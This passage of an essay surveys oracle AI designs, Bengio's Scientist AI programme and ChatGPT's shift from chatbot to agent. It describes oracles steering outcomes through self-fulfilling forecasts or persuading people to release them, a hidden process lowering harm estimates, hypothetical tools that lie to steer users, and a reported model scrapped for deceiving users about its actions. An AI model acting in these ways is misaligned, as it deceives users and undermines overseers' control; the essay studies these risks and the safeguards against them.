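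For the operators, 40 per cent is the more useful number. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that turn out to be wrong because somebody acted. But the operators need to know what the number means, because an official who mistook it for the risk after the repairs might evacuate the valley unnecessarily.

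In the dam example, the system also erases a correct warning about once in every hundred questions. The operators can't put the question to another oracle instead, because the erased oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the other one's answer, and this would bring back the influence that the design removed. More frequent erasures would train the oracle faster but lose more warnings.

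Holtman proposes a variant that doesn't lose any answers. The oracle chooses its answer as if people will see a blank screen, although they always see the answer. It therefore has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, though it has never observed this. Holtman suggests that it learn from cases where people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that would have told them as little about the dam as a blank screen.

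### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what an answer can contain, to stop a very capable oracle from writing a message that persuades people to release it. The designers give the oracle a list of permitted answers that they believe are safe, or restrict it to messages too short to be dangerous. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. The designers also have to reward each answer separately, because an oracle that could gain from later answers might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking ones.

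A short list doesn't protect the bank. If the newspaper asks whether the bank will fail, "no" has a 95 per cent chance of being right and "yes" has a 98 per cent chance, so an oracle rewarded for being right does best by answering "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. If o = ∅ stands for giving no answer and R(o′) is the reward for a possible answer o′, the condition is

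argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)]

where argmax picks out the answer with the highest expected reward. The question about the bank fails this test, since the best answer is "no" if the oracle stays silent and "yes" otherwise. Unfortunately, people can apply the test only if they already have a good idea of how depositors would react.

The design also removes much of what makes an oracle attractive. The oracle can't explain its choice or suggest a drug that isn't on the list. If the longest safe message is five bits, the oracle can choose among only 32 answers, but a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. Getting half of the answer from each of two oracles would let them assemble a dangerous message together, unless people can check the first half before requesting the second.

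In return, people can ask questions that have no clear right answer, such as which research project deserves money. They can fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick seems to have turned out. This means paying for a second project each time. The list also eases Michael Wilson's worry about asking an oracle for a plan, since people wrote or approved every plan on it before the oracle chose one.

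### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because anyone who asks this and then reads the answer knew from the start that the assumption would be false. People consult an oracle to act on its answers, so Heitzig does not try to remove its influence. He worries about how an answer is chosen when several would remain true after people read them. In the bank example, both 5 and 98 per cent qualify, and whatever picks between them decides whether the bank survives. A capable system could learn to pick the answer that leads to the outcome it prefers.

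He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, which it calculates by a rule that people have fixed in advance. Let f(C) be the probability that the bank fails if the oracle answers with the set C, and f(∅) the probability if it declines to answer. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C, so that the resulting probability is among those announced, is not enough to determine the answer. The sets {5%} and {98%} both meet this requirement but have no element in common, so there is no single smallest set for a rule to select. The entire range from 0 to 100 per cent also meets it, but gives depositors no information.

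Heitzig's condition is stricter because it allows for readers who take only part of the answer seriously. It is

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

In words, the set must contain every probability that could come about if people acted on some part of it, and no others. The parts include the whole set and no answer at all. The answer therefore stays true whichever part people act on. Enlarging the set adds parts without removing any, so it can only add possible reactions. The Knaster-Tarski theorem then guarantees that some set satisfies the condition and that one such set is contained in all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set.

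The oracle can find the set by starting with the case where it says nothing about the bank. The risk is then 5 per cent, so 5 per cent goes into the set. If it announces 5 per cent, the risk is still 5 per cent, so nothing is added and the answer is {5%}. The 98 per cent forecast never enters the set because none of the reactions along the way leads to a run.

Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant, whose answer starts with the risk if the oracle says nothing and every self-consistent forecast. For the bank, the answer must therefore include 98 per cent as well as 5. If hearing "5 or 98 per cent" frightens depositors as much as hearing 98 alone, the answer is {5%, 98%}. If it causes a milder panic, with a 20 per cent risk of a run, the answer must also include 20 per cent and any further probabilities that this addition produces. The variant treats the possibilities more evenly, but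 publishing its answer might cause the run.

Heitzig leaves open which version is better, and his example shows why the choice is hard. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would all be self-consistent, and without a forecast the chance is 40 per cent. The smallest set includes 10 per cent but neither 80 nor 90, so she never learns that her company would probably succeed if everyone expected it to. The even-handed answer runs from 10 to 90 per cent, which is true but doesn't help her much. A rule can stop the oracle from choosing between these futures, but whoever picks the rule still decides which of them the founder hears about.

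His method handles the dam better than a single number could. If the oracle says nothing, the risk is 40 per cent. Announcing 40 per cent makes the operators lower the water, which reduces the risk to 1 per cent, but announcing only 1 per cent would leave them idle and the risk at 40 per cent. If they also act when they see both figures, the method's answer is the set {1%, 40%}, which stays true after they have read it. But the set doesn't show which figure goes with which action. "40 per cent if you do nothing, 1 per cent if you lower the water" would be a better answer, and a person could get it by asking two questions.

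In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) leave the choice between self-consistent forecasts to separate code that follows criteria people can audit. Heitzig offers his rule as one such criterion.

### What has to be true for the designs to work

In the bank example, both the counterfactual oracle and Heitzig's smallest set depend on it being harmless to print no forecast. Suppose the newspaper has printed a forecast every month for years and one month leaves the space blank. Depositors might suspect that it is hiding bad news and start a run. The risk without a forecast would then be 98 per cent, so both methods would give 98 per cent, and printing that figure would cause the run the designers wanted to avoid. To prevent this, the newspaper would have to make blanks so routine that readers ignored them.

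The counterfactual oracle also needs a person or a program to check its answers in the erased cases. A computer can easily look up a share price, but doctors would have to try a medical treatment whenever the system erased the forecast about it, or the oracle would learn nothing about whether the treatment works. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues consider asking an oracle how to secure a healthy climate a hundred years from now. In principle people could follow the advice for a century and then reward the oracle, but that is far too slow for training, and bad advice could do enormous damage in the meantime. The researchers also describe an alternative in which two systems argue in front of a user and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. This makes long-term questions possible, but it again rewards a system for its effect on a person. The automatic check also has to be secure, because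 if the oracle's answer could tamper with the program that scores it, the erased cases would give the oracle a reason to give such an answer.

The low-bandwidth oracle and Heitzig's method need a reliable account of how readers would respond to answers they have never seen, which may be even harder to get. Heitzig takes the function f as given, and lists as an open problem how to estimate it when only the answer the oracle gives is ever tested. A newspaper that has always printed 5 per cent has no record of what happens after it prints 98, and printing 98 to find out might destroy the bank. It could study runs on other banks, but those depositors were reading other newspapers and may have responded to them differently.

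Readers' reactions can also change over time. People will move more money in response to a forecaster that has been right for ten years than to a new one. The AI label may have its own effect. In one of the studies by Naito and Shirado, participants who had been told nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy guessed that it was right about 62 per cent of the time. The counterfactual oracle is less exposed to this problem, because it has to predict only what happens when nobody reads its answer.

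Even if every assumption holds, these designs address only the drift caused by an oracle choosing answers for their effects. Suppose the bank is already in trouble and has a 60 per cent chance of failing if nobody says anything. A counterfactual oracle answers 60 per cent, the newspaper prints it, and the resulting run raises the risk to 98 per cent. The oracle had nothing to gain from the run, but depositors still lose their money. An editor could have prevented the run by holding back the forecast, but would then have been acting as a nanny, deciding for the depositors' own good what they should know.

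People can also come to rely on a counterfactual oracle, even though, unlike the system in Oberman's example, it gains nothing from their dependence. They can stop checking its answers, and its owners can let it place trades. A regulator could decide to close any bank with a forecast above 30 per cent. The oracle would still be estimating what would happen if nobody read its answer, but its forecasts would determine which banks closed.

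## Scientist AI: training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

The counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles are built to earn a high score, and their designers try to make sure that influencing readers can't raise it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to train a forecaster that never acquires a goal, in a programme he calls Scientist AI. The 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describes a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and his colleagues hoped the system would help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on building superintelligent systems more safely.

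*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) supplies the equations that the proposal lacked, along with a theorem about how unlikely training is to produce a dangerous system. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build the proposed system.

### Predicting a liar without being one

Anyone who forecasts human affairs has to predict what people who lie and scheme will do, but can do this without lying. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares a forecaster that steers events to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly.

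In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, or favouring one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning, while a kitchen scale's only action is to display a weight. The researchers argue that removing any one of the three parts greatly reduces the danger, and they want to keep the intelligence while limiting the other two.

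Bengio thinks today's chatbots pick up unintended goals in two ways. They first learn to imitate human writing, which reflects human goals, including staying alive. Developers then reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI addresses the first problem by changing the training data and the second by changing the training signal.

### From a claim on a forum to a probability

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks how likely it is that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Much of the evidence will be things people have written. Suppose a man on an internet forum says that he tried the procedure and it worked. An ordinary language model would learn from his post to write more text like it. The training data for Scientist AI would instead record that he made this claim on this forum on this date, which is true even if he was lying.

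Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They write facts in a different form, reserved for direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements. Anything doubtful is recorded as a communication act, and converting the source texts in this way is called contextualisation. When the system trains on the forum post, it must also consider, as one possible explanation of the man's claim, that the procedure really works. This hypothesis is written in the same form as the facts, so a user can ask for the probability that the procedure works rather than the probability that somebody would say it does.

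The right answer, in this design, is the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability you reach by starting from an initial estimate and revising it for each piece of evidence, according to how much likelier the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true:

new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true)

If one in ten procedures of this kind works, the odds that a given one works are 1 to 9. If a post claiming success is twice as likely when the procedure works as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. If there is then also a published measurement that is 5.5 times as likely when the procedure works, the odds rise to 11 to 9, or 55 per cent, the figure in LawZero's example. A thousand copies of the post would hardly change the odds, because people repost claims they have never tested.

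No computer could do this exactly for everything anyone has written, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate it. The training penalty is zero only when all of its answers match the posterior. A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements to consider, such as "the man tried the procedure himself". If there is a 50 per cent chance that he did, and the procedure has an 80 per cent chance of working if he did and a 30 per cent chance if he did not, the overall chance that it works is again 55 per cent. The user can read and question these intermediate statements.

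Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, meaning that the data and the initial assumptions determine them, without any wish to influence the reader. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong if the evidence is thin or misleading. The system is also not guaranteed to find moral truth. It records "torture is wrong" as something a person said, without settling whether the statement can be true or false.

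The factual form may not keep its meaning outside science. Mathematics and computer programs supply plenty of certain facts, but people mostly want answers about politics, psychology and each other, where the data consist almost entirely of claims. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in 2026, said he could imagine the method working well on these subjects or failing completely. Bengio replied that if it failed, it would do so by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be fairly safe, but it isn't guaranteed. The 2026 paper treats the network's understanding of such statements as an assumption that still has to be tested, for example by checking that the network gives the same answer to a question and its translation.

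### An earlier attempt with ordinary language models

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, had also hoped to get useful work out of a pure predictor, but they started from language models of the existing kind. They compared such a model to a program that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. If you show the program a researcher starting a project, you can ask what the camera would show a year later and perhaps read the finished research.

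The weakness is that the model can only take in and predict observations. You can ask whether the camera will show a diamond in the vault, but a thief may have put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. You could ask what a chemistry article about the toxin would say, but not whether the article was right. Labelling each text with its source helps only a little, because the label is another observation that somebody could have faked.

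Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a model predicting the writing of other AIs. If you ask for a brilliant paper from the future, the most likely author may be an AI, possibly a hostile one, and a good predictor would then write what that AI would write. Their main remedy was to word the request so that the most likely author was human.

Scientist AI would treat a paper by a hostile machine as one more communication act, and the user would ask whether the paper's claims were true. This is a real advance if statements in the factual form track the truth, but if they track only what reliable-sounding sources say, the user again sees only what appears to be true.

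### Training that ignores what the answers do

The second change is consequence-invariant training. Nothing the Predictor's answers cause in the world may reward it, penalise it or help to select it. It learns from a fixed set of records. If somebody reads the answer about the toxin and poisons a neighbour, the news report can become an ordinary record in a later Predictor's training data, but it cannot change the Predictor that gave the answer.

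Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers had assumed an oracle would learn by being rewarded for good predictions for as long as it ran. Such an oracle might lie today to get more computing power, or to make the world simpler and easier to predict. The Predictor would gain nothing by lying, since its task is to explain records that already exist. It also doesn't need to have answers erased, as the counterfactual oracle does, because nobody has to wait to see what happens when a forecast goes unread.

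The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks. During training, the questions take the form "if you were to answer 55 per cent, what would happen?", for many possible answers. Bengio and colleagues block any signal from the predicted effects back to the answer, and leave the choice between self-fulfilling answers to separate code. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate replies to these what-if questions is still an open problem.

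Formally, training is consequence-invariant if swapping two futures that are indistinguishable on the evidence so far makes no difference to how training treats the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up is whatever the Predictor announces, provided the figure is between 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor that favoured the number 10 could bring the counter there, undetected by any test of accuracy, by announcing 75 per cent whenever the counter was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above.

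Up and down are interchangeable in this example, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that announces 75 per cent at +5 must announce 25 per cent at −5, which pushes the counter further from 10. It therefore cannot always push the counter towards 10. But a Predictor that always pushed the counter towards zero would treat both sides alike and pass the test. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say that the formal requirement is hard to verify by watching a system's behaviour.

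The rule applies to developers as well as to the training code. Developers may compare versions of the Predictor on the fixed records, but not by what happened after release. Most software companies routinely release two versions of a product and keep the one whose users come back more often. Doing this with the Predictor would break the rule, even if the training code stayed the same.

### A guardrail that can withhold the answer

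Suppose the Predictor has given the toxin query a probability of 55 per cent. The Predictor sits inside ordinary software called the scaffold. Before the user sees the figure, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of an outcome that the designers have listed as harmful, first if this user learns the figure and then if the user learns nothing. In LawZero's example, the first probability is 30 per cent, and the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the answer.

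The 2026 paper measures the added risk in log-odds. If p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ the probability without it, the increase is

Δ = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

and the scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold. Suppose p₀ is 2 per cent. Then Δ is about 3.0, which means that answering multiplies the odds of harm by 21. But if the procedure is in every library and p₀ is already 28 per cent, Δ is only about 0.1, and the scaffold might release the figure. It counts only the harm that its own answer would add.

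Silence is often the cautious choice, as this comparison assumes, but a doctor treating a poisoned patient may need the same figure that a poisoner wants. The guardrail can tell them apart only if the scaffold has some information about who is asking. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that LawZero will have to restrict access to the system. Members of the public might be allowed to ask only factual questions, not, for instance, what an expert chemist would do in their place.

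So the Predictor could be a pure oracle while the system around it was a nanny. Refusing to help a poisoner protects other people, and few would call that nannying. But the designers choose which outcomes count as harm, and they could include a user's bad investment or unhealthy diet. If they included the failure of a bank, the guardrail would hold back a forecast that would set off a run, as the newspaper's editor might have done. Bengio says society should set the threshold. His design at least puts the decision in a written rule that outsiders can inspect, instead of inside a neural network.

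### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Training never reaches the exact posterior. It might stop at a Predictor that is accurate about nearly everything and underestimates harm just where it matters, so that the guardrail lets the wrong things through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, compared with never answering at all. Their theorem bounds the chance of ending up with one:

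P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when all possible Predictors are sorted, before any training, into bands with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the theorem gives no protection. The proof takes only a few lines, because the share in each band after training is at most C × R, and so is the average over all the bands, but it is hard to show that R and C are small.

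The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make a hundred healthy users ill. If this takes a hundred harmful replies to each user, the guardrail has to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

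Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale. The theorem does not assume independence, which errors with a common cause would violate. Suppose one Predictor in a million has learned that flattery is harmless. That one mistake might lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, and R would then be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this in the paper's appendix, where they say that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

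The argument that C is small rests on consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Without that reward, training gets no feedback when it moves closer to a dangerous Predictor, so it is less likely to find one. It could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if they had something in common with accurate ones.

Nobody can yet calculate either number. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Random sampling is unlikely to help, since almost no untrained network is as accurate as a trained one.

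The argument is weakest in cases like the toxin query. The theorem is meant for harms that need many errors or very large ones, but a single moderate error could release the 55 per cent figure to a poisoner. The rarity of coordinated errors would not protect against that.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, so the data must contain enough information to recognise the hazard. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee that even a perfect Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. If each answer added just under 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects added up, 500 answers would multiply the odds by nearly 150. Someone who wanted the toxin could split the question into small pieces, so the scaffold would need to track earlier queries.

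### Objections and replies

The 2025 proposal warned that even innocuous goals can lead a system to preserve itself and gather power, and accurate prediction might be such a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards a Predictor for improving its future accuracy, and that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, like an oracle that is reset after every question. They seem right about what training rewards, but that doesn't settle what a large network might learn as a side effect.

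Bengio and colleagues also consider that a process with aims of its own could develop inside the network and produce sensible explanations while quietly lowering the harm estimates. They argue that it would have to show up in the written explanations or else make coordinated errors, which are rare according to the theorem. The claim that it would show up in the explanations faces a known problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out internally and not what a person would say. They claim only a partial solution to this problem, because some of what a network represents may not be expressible in words. The claim that coordinated errors are rare depends on the same two numbers that nobody can calculate.

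The theorem concerns what the Predictor might do because of unintended goals, not how its owners might misuse it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than losing control of the AI. An honest forecaster would be very useful to such a group, and its members could switch off the guardrail.

### What exists so far

LawZero has published a design and arguments for it, but its research page lists no trained Predictor. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built. The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no algorithm for it.

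Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. LawZero could train small models from scratch, with fewer than about ten billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Or it could take a large existing model and continue training it by the new method. The second option would be cheaper and give a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply, because the model would have started by imitating people. He hopes to show that deception falls as the new training continues while ability does not. LawZero has already had trouble measuring ability. It found that the benchmark scores of most openly available models drop after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests.

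Money is less of a problem than it was. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions would pay for a demonstration, but training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. Wiblin pointed out that a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's prediction that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, since the big companies would surely be investing in it if that were true. Bengio answered that they did not yet understand the method, because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition left them little attention for anything new. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so the first reason is getting weaker.

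### Turning the Predictor into an agent

An honest oracle can easily be turned into an agent. A program lists possible actions, queries the Predictor for the probability that each one will achieve the user's goal, carries out the best one and repeats the process. The Predictor only answers questions honestly, but the system as a whole acts. Wiblin recalled that people had once raised this as a criticism of the plan. Bengio now presents it as the next stage of his research, because companies are building agents and customers are asking for them.

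Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how such a system might handle a software repair. The scaffold proposes installing a patch. The Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The scaffold compares these estimates with limits set in advance, then installs the patch, refers the decision to a person or falls back on a safer option. In routine cases, people make their decision when they choose the limits, rather than at the time of the repair.

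A program that searches through thousands of actions for the best score also tends to find those whose harm the Predictor underestimates. Bengio proposes training one network both to choose actions and to judge harm, and rejecting actions when the network is unsure of its own estimate. He believes the same kind of guarantee can be proved for this version, but the 2026 theorem does not cover it. Lu and Bengio would also limit the agent's permissions and add independent checks and a separate monitor that the agent cannot detect or alter.

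## How ChatGPT went from answering to acting

Bengio moves on to agents because companies are building them and customers want them. His reason echoes a dispute that began ten years before ChatGPT, over whether very capable AI would have to act or whether people could keep it as a tool that computes and displays results. Both sides can now test their claims against ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 as a program that could only write replies. By December 2026 the company was selling an assistant that browses the web, sends email and shops.

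### The case for tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was running the charity evaluator GiveWell. People asked him about the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, so often that he wrote a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He complained that the institute was planning for AI agents with carefully designed goals and ignoring a safer option.

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program is not designed to make drivers follow its route, so it has no built-in incentive to trick them. Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises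 the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that scored well, whereas the agent carries out A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always write the version that displays the result. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make anything happen, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive its users, even if it were far more intelligent than they were. People could then ask it how to build a safe agent.

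Some of Karnofsky's critics had said that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of acting. Karnofsky replied that it could tell people what data to collect and why. Over time, its users could let it skip human review of particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes how a tool that keeps being right drifts into acting without review.

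Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* focuses on how a machine displays its results, a step that looks harmless. A map shows a driver nearly everything that matters about a route. But if a machine proposes a DNA sequence and reports that it will produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check the claim by reading the sequence, and the full calculation would be far too long to read. The program has to select what to tell people, so its code must contain some measure of a good explanation.

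Yudkowsky argues that the obvious ways to score a program's explanations fail. If the program scores explanations by how accurate their predictions turn out to be, it could tell a patient who wants the cheapest way to be rid of a disease that death is certain and near. If the patient then despaired and committed suicide, the prediction would be accurate and the disease would be gone at no treatment cost. If the program scores explanations by how well things turn out, it will lie whenever a lie leads the person to the better action, which would make it a nanny.

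Karnofsky seems right about route planners, and Yudkowsky's objection gets stronger as answers become harder to check. A smaller disagreement between them matters more to the history of ChatGPT. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to arrive as a tool because nearly all software he knew of worked that way. Yudkowsky replied that people notice only the software that talks to them. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds, all without a person's approval. Engineers keep a person in the process when the person's advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and Yudkowsky thought it usually isn't.

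### Why agents might win anyway

The essayist Gwern Branwen turned this point about cost into a general prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. His argument has two parts, one about economics and one about learning.

The economic half starts from what customers want. A driver wants to be at the destination, and good directions are a substitute for that. People also slow machines down. If a person takes up a share h of the time each decision needs, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

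1/h

so a trader who accounts for half of the delay limits the firm to doubling its speed. The limit tightens as the machine improves. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Approval is 10 per cent of the total. When a better program needs only six seconds, approval takes up 91 per cent, and the owners have a much stronger reason to get rid of it.

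Meanwhile the person may be contributing less. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. In the 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games.

The other half of the argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program learning to recognise pets from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will improve faster if it can request more photographs of cats. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, began by predicting moves from human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that nobody had played.

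Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only communicate. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof is also only about performance. Someone might prefer a route planner that can only plan routes because they wouldn't have to check what else it did.

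He concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow agents down or stop them in some fields, and he expects customers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. The thesis is hard to refute because it allows these exceptions and predicts a direction without a date, though the direction could still have been wrong.

### From a text box to an assistant with its own computer

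The main steps in ChatGPT's history weakened the three conditions for an oracle at different times.

| Date | Product | Condition it weakened | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Plugins | Leaving the acting to people | OpenAI, after requests from users |
| January and July 2025 | Operator, then ChatGPT agent | Leaving the acting to people | OpenAI; users set each task |
| September 2025 | Pulse | Speaking only when asked | OpenAI |
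| December 2025 | Instacart app | Answering only what was asked | OpenAI and Instacart |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Leaving the choosing and acting to people | OpenAI; users and employers decide what needs approval |
| September 2026 | Dots | All three | OpenAI; users supply the goals and the access |

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a model that "interacts in a conversational way". The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that ChatGPT turned down questions about current topics because it had no internet access. It replied only when prompted, and the reader decided what to do with the answer. Even then it was not quite a pure oracle, because OpenAI had trained it to challenge mistaken premises and refuse some requests.

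Plugins connected ChatGPT to other companies' services and let it act through them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) says that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched. CMSWire quotes OpenAI's assurance that plugins would perform only "safe, constrained actions", and only at a user's explicit request.

By June 2023, Willison (2023) reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman thought ChatGPT's plugins had not yet shown product-market fit, meaning that customers did not really want them. Willison, a programmer, used ChatGPT's browsing and code-running modes daily but no plugin from an outside developer. He agreed with a colleague that if you know what you want, a few clicks on a website are often easier than a chat. This is evidence against the idea that customers simply want an AI to act for them. It is still compatible with Gwern's thesis, because using the agents of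 2023 was considerably worse than doing the task yourself.

OpenAI tried again in January 2025 with Operator, which used a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. It built the same ability into ChatGPT agent, which launched on July 17 (MacRumors, 2025). In both products, the user handed over a task and the software chose the steps.

Pulse, launched that September, dropped a different condition by preparing updates for users without waiting for a question. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, saying it would help "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo promised that users would stay in control because their feedback shapes what Pulse does. Axios was less sure that people wanted this, and recalled Clippy, the animated paperclip that annoyed Microsoft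 Office users.

The remaining condition, answering only what was asked, was dropped with less attention. Under a partnership with the grocery service Instacart, OpenAI has ChatGPT suggest Instacart's app when users mention food, recipes or meal ideas. Someone who asks how long to bake an apple pie may therefore also be told where to buy apples. Users can easily ignore the suggestion, but it answers a question that they didn't ask and that a shop would want them to ask.

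OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced in July that ChatGPT could "move beyond answering questions". Its new agent, ChatGPT Work, can spend hours on a project and repeat jobs on a schedule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products, as saying that the aim is to build "your own personal agent" for everything in a user's life.

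### Dots and the race with Muse

Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, come closest to that aim. A dot is an assistant with its own computer in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. It then keeps working between conversations. Since late October it has also been able to text some users about things that may be relevant to them. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a dot can, among other things, browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to it.

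OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of how little this can leave for the person to do. A dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user makes the final decision, but the dot has already found the problem, judged it worth some effort and worked out what to do. Most people would be glad of the $300, but they would never learn of the cases the dot judged too small to mention.

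A dot is still not a nanny, because it works towards goals its user has given it. In Bostrom's terms, it is mostly a genie with standing orders. It resembles a nanny more when it decides what deserves attention and speaks up without being asked.

Users also have to take more on trust with a dot than with the 2022 chatbot, because everything the chatbot did was on the screen, while an agent's user usually has only the agent's report of what it did. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) notes that the day before the launch, OpenAI said it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots ran on an older model that the company considered much better behaved.

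Competitors were moving in the same direction. Meta launched its assistant, Muse, on 8 September, three weeks before Dots, and Anthropic launched Claude Duet on 21 October (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). Three large companies releasing similar products within about six weeks is roughly what one would expect from Gwern's economic argument. This doesn't prove that customers were abandoning chatbots, because companies also copy each other's products before they know whether those products will succeed.

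Muse's funding plan gives Meta an incentive that the argument left out. Muse is free, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Under that plan, Meta would earn nothing when Muse answers a question and the user buys nothing. Meta therefore has a reason to prefer action over advice, even when the user would be equally happy with either, and to nudge people towards buying. The incentive alone does not show that Muse does so.

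Cost has worked against the move from answering to acting. In Gwern's model the person is the expensive part, but agents also use far more computing power than a chat does. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Altman why only the most expensive plans had Dots at first, and Altman mentioned the computing cost and the chance to learn how people used them. By December OpenAI had a model that cost about a seventh as much on harder everyday tasks, and it extended Dots from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 one.

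### What people use ChatGPT for

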